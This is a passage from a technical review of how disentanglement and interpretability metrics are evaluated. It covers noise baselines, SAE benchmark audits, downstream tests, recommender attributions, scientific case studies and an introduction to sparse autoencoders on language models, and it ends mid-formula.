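Having more latents than factors causes the opposite problem. When every latent was a linear mixture of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the latents were no less mixed. This is probably because a few of 50 random mixtures of five factors are close to a single factor, and the predictor relies on those. Other codes spread each factor over its own group of latents without mixing factors. For these, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 over a similar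 range, while DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

### Scores for pure noise

With few samples, even random numbers can seem to match the factors. The correlation between a noise latent and a factor is zero on average, but in n samples it typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. Because MCC looks for the best match, it picks out the largest of these accidents. With m latents to choose from, Joshi and colleagues estimate that noise should score roughly

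√(2 ln m / n)

The table compares this estimate with the scores they report for noise with as many latents as factors.

| Latents per sample (m/n) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported MCC | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Estimate | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Noise scores 0.83 when there are half as many latents as samples. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when the ratio of latents to samples was high, while R² stayed near zero because it measures how well predictions fit new samples.

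The reported MCC values are hard to explain, though. The paper attributes the gap between them and its estimates to approximations that are loose for small samples, but this doesn't seem to account for all of it. The estimates in the table match a code with ten latents. With that many latents and 20 samples, the strongest of ten chance correlations is typically about 0.42, so an ordinary MCC should be near 0.4. Noise clearly scores well above zero, but perhaps not as high as 0.83.

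### What this means for large pretrained models

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one latent per ten samples. Their example of a Llama language model with 4,096 activations and a few hundred samples is far over this limit. Large models often exceed it, because they have thousands of activations per layer and there are often fewer labelled samples than activations.

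In their own formula, the noise score depends more on the number of samples than on the ratio of latents to samples. For 4,096 latents, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 with 50 samples, 0.20 with 400 and only 0.05 with 8,192, even though the last case still has one latent for every two samples. An MCC of 0.6 would therefore be barely above chance with 50 samples but well above it with 8,192. More samples don't solve the problem of extra latents, however. With labels for ten concepts, there are about 400 latents per concept, far beyond the range in which DCI disentanglement already rose to 0.80 for a mixed code.

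Researchers often study such models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Random baselines also do well on the scores used to evaluate SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting labelled properties from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomises the language model instead of the SAE, and finds that several common scores don't always distinguish the random model from the trained one.

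Standard test suites have the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the usual suite for SAEs. The audit repeated SAEBench's measurements with new random seeds, compared its scores with known answers on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether the scores could distinguish stages of training. Two scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several of these checks at their standard settings. Even the most reliable score was poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

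### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is a noise baseline. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code with the same number of latents, factors and samples, and publishing the result beside the real score. This catches scores that are high by chance, but not mixed codes that score well because the factors are correlated or there are many latents. For codes with more latents than factors, they also recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those for codes that have one latent per factor. It would also be useful to score a deliberately mixed code of the same size as the real one, to show how high a mixed code scores on the metric.

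Repeating the measurement also helps. With 10,000 images, Locatello and colleagues found that two runs of the same score ranked models similarly, but with 100 images the rankings were clearly less stable. Carbonneau and colleagues advise reporting the average and the spread over several runs. They consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, while Locatello and colleagues suggest applying DCI's formula to both decision-tree importances and mutual information. Both recommendations predate the finding that DCI disentanglement can rise with the number of latents, so they are safest for codes with few latents. If the factors are correlated and an experimenter can control them, a test set in which they vary independently would remove that source of error from every score.

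Using several metrics helps only if readers can see where they disagree. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their average position on four scores, which cover independence, disentanglement, informativeness and response to interventions. It leaves out modularity because its chance level is high. Averaging is better than choosing one favourable score, but it can hide a conflict. If the ranking used only MIG and DCI disentanglement, the Shapes3D pair would tie for first place, and readers would not see that one model probably has duplicate latents.

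Most of these scores never involve the decoder, so anyone who plans to edit a code should also measure how its latents affect the output. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) did this for 90 models in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, setting one latent at a time to a fixed value and recording how much the picture changed. Within each dataset, models with higher DCI scores tended to have latents with weaker effects.

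## Tests of usefulness and explanation without human judges

Even a reliable disentanglement score would measure only how a code is arranged, not whether that arrangement makes the code more useful or easier to explain. Researchers have used software to test for both benefits, by training programs on the code and scoring automatic explanations of what those programs do.

### Learning new tasks from the code

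One original argument for separating factors was that programs should need fewer examples to learn a new task. Locatello and colleagues tested this on their 14,000 models. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees to predict the true factors from each code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. This ratio would be higher for disentangled codes if they needed fewer examples, but it was not reliably higher. The clearest exception was decision trees on Shapes3D. Models with better disentanglement scores often gave more accurate predictions overall, at least on the dSprites variants, but this may be because some scores also reflect how much information a code holds.

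Predicting single factors is easy, and disentanglement seems to help more with a harder task. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, turned dSprites and Shapes3D into puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses among six answers. One to three factors, such as the object's colour, stay constant within every row, and the solver has to work out which. The researchers trained 360 encoders with the usual VAE-based methods, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting codes.

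The reasoning networks with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate for the first 20,000 training steps. By 100,000 steps this advantage had mostly gone, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better than disentanglement did. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the "few-sample" stage lasted for up to 640,000 puzzles. The scores that best predicted early accuracy were mostly those that are higher when each latent encodes only one factor, while MIG and SAP predicted it only weakly. Locatello and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with Ada-GVAE and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes.

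Encoding factors in separate latents might also make predictions fairer, because a classifier could ignore the latents for irrelevant factors. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees to predict one factor from the codes of 12,600 models, then measured how much the predictions shifted with a second factor that was independent of the first. Suppose a classifier predicts each of the three dSprites shapes for a third of all images, but for small images it predicts an ellipse half the time and each of the other shapes a quarter of the time. Its predictions for small images then differ from its overall predictions by 17 percentage points. On five of the seven datasets, the average shift reached 15 to 25 points for some models.

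Higher scores on every disentanglement metric except modularity correlated with lower unfairness, and DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation. But more accurate classifiers were also fairer, so the researchers compared each model with five others of similar accuracy. This weakened the correlation, which means that accuracy accounted for some of the apparent benefit of disentanglement. For several metrics, the correlation did not hold on SmallNORB or Shapes3D.

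The results for new combinations of factors are worse. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D with some combinations left out, then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing images. When only a few combinations were missing, such as ellipses of certain sizes and angles in one corner, all the models could reconstruct them. When every square in the right half of the picture was missing, all the models failed, however disentangled they were. A decoder that received the true factors as input failed too. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there during training.

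Mahon and colleagues found that classifiers did well on a random test set but were often near chance on new combinations of shape and size, so the new combinations caused the poor results. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with benefits in specific settings. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), highly disentangled models still struggle when factors interact.

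A representation's usefulness to a program is only indirect evidence that people can interpret it. A decision tree can learn the scrambled size latent with a few extra splits, and a linear classifier can undo the sum-and-difference code. Both work without names for the latents. A person may need a code to be simple in ways that don't matter to a program trained on thousands of examples.

The experiment by Montero and colleagues comes closest to testing what a person would need. Their decoder took the true factors as inputs, but its training data had no squares on the right. Someone who knew that one input set the shape and another the position would expect the decoder to draw a square on the right when both were set that way, and it didn't. Interpretability in Whitney's sense means being able to predict the effect of a change, and here the input labels would have led this person to predict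 wrongly for combinations missing from the training data.

### Disentanglement and feature attributions in recommenders

Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, measured interpretability itself, though still without people. A recommender turns a user's past choices into a code and uses it to predict what else the user will choose. The study covered five such models:

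- PureSVD, a simple matrix factorisation;
- MultiDAE and MultiVAE, two autoencoders;
- β-VAE;
- MacridVAE, which is designed to separate a user's different intentions.

The data came from MovieLens (films), GoodReads (children's books), Amazon (CDs) and Yelp, with between 6,040 and 117,293 users per dataset. Results are averages over five random seeds.

None of these datasets has known generative factors, so the researchers constructed some. For three datasets, they grouped the 100 most popular tags into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of the user's items belonged to it. For GoodReads, they did the same with readers' bookshelves, after merging similar ones by hand. A factor is something like whether a user mostly watches a certain kind of film.

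For each factor, they trained boosted trees to predict from a user's code whether the factor applied. They computed the DCI disentanglement and completeness scores from the importance of each latent in these trees. They then analysed the same trees with LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a single prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that prediction, while SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

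Averaging the size of these contributions over all users gives each factor a profile of how heavily its classifier relies on each latent. The interpretability scores, LIME-global and SHAP-global, are the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of profiles. This divergence is 0 if two classifiers rely on the same latents in the same proportions, and 1 if they rely on entirely different latents.

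The table shows the results for Amazon CDs. NDCG@10 measures recommendation quality and is higher when items the user chose appear near the top of a list of ten.

| Model | DCI disentanglement | LIME-global | SHAP-global | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureSVD | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| MultiDAE | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
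| MacridVAE | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Dervishaj and colleagues compared disentanglement and interpretability scores using repeated-measures correlation, which removes differences between group averages and measures whether two scores rise and fall together within groups. They calculated it for each dataset, with runs grouped by model, and for each model, with runs grouped by dataset. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.95.

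Recommendation quality had no such consistent link with disentanglement. Some correlations were significant within datasets, but none were significant within models. MacridVAE gave the best recommendations on all four datasets but had the highest DCI disentanglement score only on GoodReads. PureSVD had the highest score on Amazon and Yelp, where its recommendations were worse than those of every neural model. The results don't support the common belief that disentanglement makes a model less accurate.

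Dervishaj and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier results, and largely failed. In 2021, Preksha Nema and two colleagues had reported a DCI disentanglement of 0.48 for β-VAE on GoodReads. Dervishaj and colleagues got 0.11, 78 percent lower. On MovieLens the drop seems to be even larger, from 0.75 to 0.13. (Their comparison with the earlier work lists 0.19 for MovieLens, but this is the Yelp score.) They tried other classifiers without success, and they did not have access to the original code. Some of the difference could come from how the factors were constructed, or from the number of latents, which they tuned and Nema and colleagues had fixed.

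### How much of the link is built in

The correlation of 0.51 to 0.95 looks like the best quantitative support so far for the claim that disentangled codes are more interpretable, but both kinds of score come from the same classifiers, and both are high when different factors depend on different latents. Suppose there are two factors and two latents. The first factor's classifier places 80 percent of its importance on latent 1 and 20 percent on latent 2, and the second factor's classifier does the reverse. Each latent's importance is then also split 80 to 20, which gives a DCI disentanglement of 0.28, as before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the profiles (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) reduces to the same formula, so it is also 0.28. The two scores are equal for any two factors, however many latents there are, provided that each factor's importances add up to 1 and both scores use the same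 importances. With more factors, DCI disentanglement is a rescaled divergence among all the profiles at once, while LIME-global and SHAP-global average over pairs.

The scores in the study can therefore differ mainly because they average differently and because one takes its importances from the trees while the others take them from LIME or SHAP. A high correlation mostly shows that these methods agree about which latents a classifier uses. They don't always agree, since on MovieLens, MacridVAE had the lowest DCI disentanglement of the five models (0.12) and the highest LIME-global score (0.34). But the study can't show that disentanglement produces interpretability, because its measure of interpretability is close to another measure of disentanglement.

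The attributions explain classifiers that predict which tags suit a user, not what the recommender will suggest. Dervishaj and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable representations need not make the whole model or its output interpretable. Like DCI, the attribution scores can miss a scrambled latent, since they depend on which latents a classifier uses and not on how it uses them. A more independent test would need a measure that can be low when DCI is high, such as how accurately someone who has seen the profiles can predict how a recommendation will change.

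### Comparison with models trained on labelled concepts

If the aim is a code with named parts, an alternative to disentanglement is to label the concepts of interest and train a network to predict them. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches by the purity of the representations they learn. A latent for size is pure if it predicts each other concept about as well as the true size label does. If large objects in the data are usually red, a pure size latent will predict colour to some extent, but no better than the size label does.

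To compute their oracle impurity score, they train a small network to predict every concept from every latent, then compare the results with predictions made from the true labels. The score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. To check that the score was needed, they built two codes for five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure code, each latent was a random value between 0.95 and 1 for yes, and between 0 and 0.05 for no. In the impure code, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so that any single latent revealed all five.

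Impurity rose from 0.05 for the pure code to 0.23 for the impure one, while MIG was 0.999 for both and DCI disentanglement fell only from 1.000 to 0.995. In this extreme case of concept leakage, someone who read 0.97 as "yes" wouldn't notice the difference between the codes, but a flexible classifier could use the hidden information.

They then compared trained models on versions of dSprites and Shapes3D with one yes-or-no concept per factor. Concept bottleneck models, which classify from their own concept predictions, had the purest codes. Concept whitening also uses labels, aligning a network's activations with labelled examples, but it was at least as impure as the unsupervised VAEs when the researchers scored latents one at a time. Two methods that discover concepts from task labels alone were more impure than some of the disentanglement methods.

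Ada-GVAE and a similar method, which both train on pairs of images, produced less pure codes than unsupervised VAEs when scored one latent at a time. Their codes were purer on a second score, which measures how well a concept can still be predicted after removing the latents most correlated with it. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to disentangled codes, because the researchers had to match latents to concepts after training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that the codes did not fully line up with the chosen concepts, so a high impurity score may partly mean that a code divides the image differently from those concepts.

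In their most informative test, they trained two bottleneck models of similar accuracy on dSprites. One restricted each concept's value to between 0 and 1, and the other allowed any number. When they replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with the correct answers, the first model became more accurate and the second less accurate. The second was also more impure. If its latents had meant only what their names suggested, correcting them should have helped. Software can run this test on any model with named latents, and unlike an attribution score, it checks whether the names predict what happens when someone edits the latents.

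### Interventions inside VAEs

Roy and colleagues applied interventions to 90 VAEs trained without concept labels, covering six versions of the network on five datasets. They measured each latent's effect as the average squared change in the image. They also altered single factors in the input and traced the effects through the encoder's layers.

On dSprites, switching to a β-VAE with β = 4 raised DCI disentanglement from 0.10 to 0.31, while the average effect of a latent fell from 8.2 to 5.0. The correlation between the two measures across model versions was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on Shapes3D. But each correlation was calculated from at most five model averages, and there was no significant relation on CelebA or SmallNORB. The paper's conclusion that this trade-off appears in every dataset is therefore too strong.

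β-VAE's heavier penalty probably causes this by pushing some latents so close to the prior that they have little effect on the decoder's output. This is harmless if the network has more latents than it needs. On MPI3D, which has seven factors, the penalty left β-VAE with eight active latents out of ten, and MIG fell from 0.085 for an ordinary VAE to 0.049. But a weaker average effect doesn't make a code harder to interpret, because an unused latent needs no explanation and a latent for rotation should change fewer pixels than one for position.

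Attempts to locate where the factors separate were less convincing. In a β-VAE trained on dSprites, the first two encoder layers carried a measurable share of the effect of changing the shape (0.14 and 0.12), but the third carried almost none (0.001). Roy and colleagues infer that early layers do most of the factor-specific processing and that the factors separate in the final step to the latents. But the layers form a single chain, so everything that reaches the latents must pass through the third layer. The low figure probably depends on how the method measures a layer's share.

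Another of their measures tests whether changes to different factors activate different units. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-II scored highest on this measure (0.68) but had the lowest DCI disentanglement of the continuous models (0.07). The network may have separate pathways that each carry a mixture of correlated attributes, such as being male and having a beard.

Roy and colleagues also counted how many units respond to only one factor. When they judged this by a latent's effect on the image, the figure was 100 percent for every model and dataset, including ordinary VAEs whose traversals visibly mix factors. In their smaller preliminary study, which used activations instead, it was between 27 and 59 percent. They attribute the gap to the change of method. The effect-based count can't show whether disentanglement makes a network easier to interpret, because it gives entangled and disentangled models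 the same score.

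## Case studies on scientific data

Most of the tests so far used data for which the experimenters already had the factors or labels. Some researchers have instead applied disentangling methods to recordings from brains, atoms and patients, hoping to learn something new from the latents. How much such a case shows depends on what scientists already knew, who interpreted the latents, and whether evidence from outside the model supports the interpretation.

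### Face neurons in macaques

Macaques have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Neuroscientists already knew that each neuron in one patch, called AM, responds to a face's position along one direction in a space of possible faces. The standard description of that space was the active appearance model, which requires someone to mark 80 landmarks on every photograph by hand. Principal component analysis then summarises the landmark positions and, separately, the faces after warping to a common shape. Explaining one neuron's responses took a combination of about six of these components.

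Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, looked for a simpler kind of match, in which a single β-VAE latent corresponds to a single neuron. They reused recordings of 159 AM neurons from two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained their networks on mirror images of the same photographs. Their matching score, "alignment", is DCI completeness computed from a lasso regression, with neurons in place of factors. It is high when each neuron's firing rate can be predicted from a single latent. Neurons that the latents can't predict at all don't lower the overall score.

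The β-VAE had significantly higher alignment than every baseline: the active appearance model, an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, PCA, ICA, a classifier built on the β-VAE's encoder, and VGG-Face, a large face-recognition network. Its alignment was about as high as that of random subsets of up to 50 real neurons when these were compared with the full set of 159. When the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with random weighted averages of them, alignment fell almost to the level of random latents. The β-VAE therefore matched individual neurons, not just the information they carried as a group.

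Even pure noise can score well above zero on lasso completeness, so the comparison with random latents matters more than the absolute scores. Better evidence is that, across all 400 β-VAEs that Higgins and colleagues trained, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with UDR, a label-free ranking of disentanglement that uses no neural data. The relation also held among networks that had the same β and differed only in their random seed. But the match covers little of the neurons' activity, since a single latent explained more than half as much variance as 50 components of the active appearance model did in only about 10 percent of the neurons.

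The names of the latents came from 300 people recruited online. They watched traversals of 11 latents and chose among 16 descriptions, such as "age" or "smiling", and "none of the above". On average, 32 percent chose the label used in the paper, against 12 percent expected by chance, and agreement ranged from 11 to 71 percent. Some of the disagreement was between close terms, such as hair density and hair length. The claim that neuron 136 responds to a smile therefore depends on both a statistical match between the neuron and a latent and the label these raters chose for that latent.

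Another test supports the match between latents and neurons, but not the names given to the latents. The researchers left 62 faces out of training, paired each latent with one neuron, and predicted the latents for those faces from the paired neurons alone. The β-VAE's decoder produced recognisable faces from the predictions of 12 neurons. The ordinary VAE used 27 neurons and the autoencoder 30. A second group of 300 people ranked the β-VAE's pictures above the autoencoder's but not significantly above the VAE's.

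Higgins and colleagues suggest that the visual brain may learn by disentangling. Their data can't test this directly, because the recordings come from adult monkeys and don't show how the neurons came to respond as they do. The researchers used existing recordings, so they also couldn't show the monkeys faces that varied along a single latent, which would test whether a neuron responds to the property the latent is named for or to something else that accompanies it in photographs.

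### Human brain scans

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, trained a FactorVAE with 24 latents on CelebA and used it to predict functional MRI scans of four people who had each viewed about 8,000 faces. The researchers labelled the latents themselves from traversals. They named 16, including smile, skin tone and 3D rotation, and judged the other eight entangled.

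The FactorVAE predicted brain activity about as well as an ordinary VAE with the same number of latents. This is expected because each prediction was a weighted sum of the latents, and the two models' latents were nearly linear transformations of each other, with a canonical correlation of 0.92. The scans therefore can't show which model's latents are closer to the brain's own code. Disentanglement did make it possible to name most of the latents, with little loss of accuracy.

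With these names, the researchers could identify which properties predicted activity in different brain regions. Lighting and overall image tone predicted activity in the occipital face area, towards the back of the brain. Background, smile, skin tone and one unnamed latent predicted activity in the fusiform face area, further forward. This broadly fits the older view that regions further forward represent more complex properties. The result for smiles adds to existing evidence against a strict division between regions for identity and regions for expression.

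These findings are tentative. Testing 24 latents in two regions makes 48 tests, of which two or three should pass at the 5 percent level by chance. Six passed, and the description of the statistics mentions no correction for multiple tests. The labels are also imperfect, because the lighting latent changed face width as well and the smile latent sometimes added sunglasses. Soulos and Isik point out that only a handful of the macaque neurons aligned strongly with one latent, and consider it an open question whether the brain's face code is disentangled at any scale.

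### Rediscovering known physics

Physicists have tried a similar approach on systems with known equations. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet. Its encoder compresses observations into a few latents, and its decoder uses them to answer a question. For a damped pendulum, the network took 50 positions over five seconds as input and predicted the position at some other time. Of three latents, one followed the spring constant, one followed the damping, and the third stayed almost constant.

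Iten and colleagues' best-known example starts from the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. They gave SciNet two latents and required each to change by a fixed amount at every weekly step. The trained latents were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues describe this as a switch to a heliocentric representation, which is fair, but the code is entangled by the informal definition. Both angles advance at a steady rate because the simulation uses circular orbits, so any weighted sum of them also advances steadily, and the requirement can't separate the two angles.

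All the data was simulated, and the researchers interpreted the latents by plotting them against textbook quantities. The results show that a network can recover known parameters without being told what they are, but in a real discovery there would be no textbook quantity to plot the latents against.

### Pairing observations with actions

*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* separates factors according to which experiments depend on them. Suppose that weighing an object reveals its mass m, and placing it in an electric field reveals its charge q. A code that stores m and q needs only one latent to predict each result, but a code that stores m and m + q needs both latents to predict the electric-field result, because the decoder has to subtract m from m + q. Favoring codes that use as few latents as possible in each experiment therefore rules out the mixed code.

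The network, called VAIR, builds in this preference with two encoders. One sets the mean of each latent from the observation, and the other sets the noise using only the action (the choice of experiment). The usual VAE penalty pushes latents toward more noise, so the action encoder learns to obscure with noise any latent that the decoder doesn't need for that experiment.

A theorem supports the design by showing that if every experiment uses the smallest possible set of latents, the latents that several experiments share depend only on the factors those experiments share. This guarantee covers groups of latents, so it isolates a single factor only if the group contains just one. The guarantee also depends on which experiments are available. If the charge q can only be measured together with the mass m, a code with m and m + q is as good as one with m and q.

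The researchers tested VAIR on a simulated particle with two actions, a collision with a heavier uncharged body and an electric field. One latent recorded the mass, as expected. The other recorded q/m instead of q, because a particle's acceleration in an electric field depends only on that ratio. The method worked correctly, since the ratio is the simplest quantity that predicts the result, and isolating the charge would take a different experiment. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field, treated as an uncontrolled disturbance, the results of both actions depended on mass and charge, and each latent became a mixture of the two.

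In the quantum example, each observation listed the outcome probabilities of 75 fixed measurements on a pair of qubits, and each action was a query about one of 15 standard measurements. Fifteen latents remained in use, one per action, and together formed a textbook description of the pair's state. But the list of actions largely determined this result, and the researchers note that a different set of measurements would give completely different latents. Users of the method still have to choose informative experiments, and so far the evidence comes only from simulations.

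### Real quantum experiments

In *Learning Minimal Representations of Many-Body Physics from Snapshots of a Quantum Simulator*, Møller, Fernández-Fernández and colleagues (2025) trained a VAE with a total correlation penalty on laboratory measurements of two coupled clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. In theory, one number governs this system in equilibrium. Only one of the VAE's six latents stayed active. To interpret it, they generated data at different values of the latent and computed a standard measure of how closely the two clouds were in step. The measure changed smoothly with the latent, much as theory predicts.

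They then encoded data from clouds that had cooled ten times faster, without retraining the network. At strong coupling, a second cluster of latent values appeared, and the measurements in it showed solitons, which are sudden twists in the phase between the clouds. Physicists can see these twists directly in the measurements, so this check is independent of the model. It provides little evidence about disentanglement, however, because only one latent was active and there were no others to separate it from.

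de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, report something closer to a discovery. Their data came from a square grid of atoms, each either in its ground state or in a highly excited Rydberg state. Two latents stayed active. One distinguished most of the known phases, while the other also marked an unexpected region inside a phase where order appears along the edges. An earlier machine-learning analysis had missed this region. Samples from the decoder showed order mainly at the corners of the grid.

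The physicists then searched for a short formula to pick out the region and found x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃, where each x is the state of a corner atom. A formula is easier to check than a latent, but this one isn't independent confirmation, because they fitted it to the region the latent had marked and allowed only corner atoms because they had already seen the pattern there. The formula also gave positive values in two other phases until they subtracted a second term. A better argument for the finding is that order in these grids was already known to spread inwards from the boundary, whose effect is greatest at the corners.

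De Schoulepnikoff and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new features may still be side effects of the systems' small size. They were able to test this for another unexpected region, which a latent had marked in data from a simulated chain of 15 spins. In chains of 45 and 75 spins, the region shrank and its signal weakened. The latent had picked up a real property of the short chain, but probably not a new phase of matter.

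### Biology and medicine

Independent measurements are easier to find in medicine, because patients have diagnoses, genotypes and other test results, but naming the latents can be harder. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes* links an autoencoder's latents for eye images to cardiovascular and neurological traits. To see what a latent did, the researchers moved it four standard deviations in each direction and mapped which pixels changed. Many latents produced faint changes spread over the image, which were hard to interpret biologically or clinically. The researchers see this partly as an advantage, because the network can register patterns that people can't see. A correlation with an outside measurement can show that such a latent carries medical information, but not what the latent represents.

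Other studies assign meanings to the latents before training. *The Identification of Beckwith-Wiedemann Syndrome Through Swap Disentangled Variational Autoencoder* concerns a genetic overgrowth disorder that affects the shape of the head. Its network divides 70 latents into 14 groups of five, each for one part of the head, such as the nose or chin. A clinician can then see which part a prediction depends on, although the five latents for the nose have no separate names. The test data includes patients scanned before and after surgery, which allows an unusually direct check. Surgeons know what they changed, so the latents for the rest of the head should stay about the same.

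*An Explainable Framework for the Relationship between Dementia and Metabolism Patterns* reserves one latent for the progression of dementia. The paper compares this latent with clinical measures and structural biomarkers, and checks whether confounding factors end up in other latents. The comparison with brain structure is valuable because the network models metabolism. A correlation with clinical measures is independent evidence only if those measures were not used in training. The paper also checks whether the latent's pattern matches regions that Alzheimer's disease is known to affect. This test can catch a meaningless latent, but it would also reject a true discovery in an unexpected region.

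Single-cell biology measures gene activity cell by cell, and researchers often want to separate what all cells share from what a disease or treatment changes. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) does this with two blocks of latents, one for each. The shared block has to reconstruct the data on its own, which keeps it informative. A classifier is trained to predict the condition from that reconstruction, and the shared block is penalised when the prediction is correct. The method separated the blocks better than earlier ones on synthetic, image and single-cell data, but it assumes that the shared factors are independent of the condition. If a treatment kills one type of cell, cell type is no longer independent of treatment, and the shared block can't represent it fully without revealing the condition.

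In the head-shape, dementia and single-cell studies, the latents' names come from the model's design, not from experts who examined the latents after training. This may well be more useful in a clinic. But it is evidence only that researchers can build a code around concepts they already have. It doesn't show that separating factors without labels produces latents that experts can name.

### How many attempts lie behind a success

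One convincing case shows that a method can work on a certain kind of data, but not how often it does. Some of these papers include partial evidence on this. Møller and colleagues found a single active latent across 20 training runs. Higgins and colleagues kept 51 of their 400 β-VAEs for the main comparisons, and Soulos and Isik kept one model out of about 480. Both teams selected models mainly by UDR, not by how well they matched the brain. Even so, a scientist who trains a single network should expect worse latents than these.

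Iten and colleagues state that they reported every example they tried, a rare assurance, but for the qubits they trained each network three times and kept the most accurate one. The dementia study helps anyone who wants to repeat the work by mapping the settings at which its network collapses and returns an average image whatever the input.

The case studies include no failed projects. A laboratory that trains a VAE on its own data and gets latents nobody can name has little to publish, so the published cases probably overstate the success rate by an unknown amount. To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to choose the datasets and the procedure for naming latents before training, then report every result.

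## Separating features inside models that are already trained

Most of the methods described so far shape a representation during training. That is seldom an option for a large language model, because a company has already trained it to predict text, at great expense. Researchers who want to understand such a model usually leave it unchanged and train a second network on its activations, the numbers its units compute for each piece of text. The goal is still for each latent to represent one property, but nobody has a list of the factors behind all the text on the internet to check the latents against.

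In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They started from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each meaningful concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the model fits in more features than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

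### More features than dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0),  B = (−0.5, 0.87),  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we project the activations onto its direction and count negative results as zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features. Superposition therefore works only if few features occur together. This is plausible for text, since most passages involve only a small fraction of possible topics. Larger networks also have room for more features. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine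 of about 0.03, so thousands of directions can be nearly perpendicular.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The second, for instance, rises with B and falls with C. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one explanation for it. Another is rotation, as in the sum-and-difference code, which mixes two factors across two latents. Rotating that code back gives each factor its own latent, but no rotation can give three features a neuron each when there are only two neurons.

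Templeton and colleagues distinguish their approach from the older literature on disentanglement, where researchers generally expect no more factors than dimensions. Researchers using dictionary methods expect many more. A typical VAE compresses an image into about ten latents, while the networks in this section expand a model's activations into a much longer list of values, most of which are zero for any given input.

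### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to, at a point halfway through the model. For each token (a word or part of a word), they took the list x and scaled it to a standard average length. The encoder then computes the strength of each feature i:

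fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

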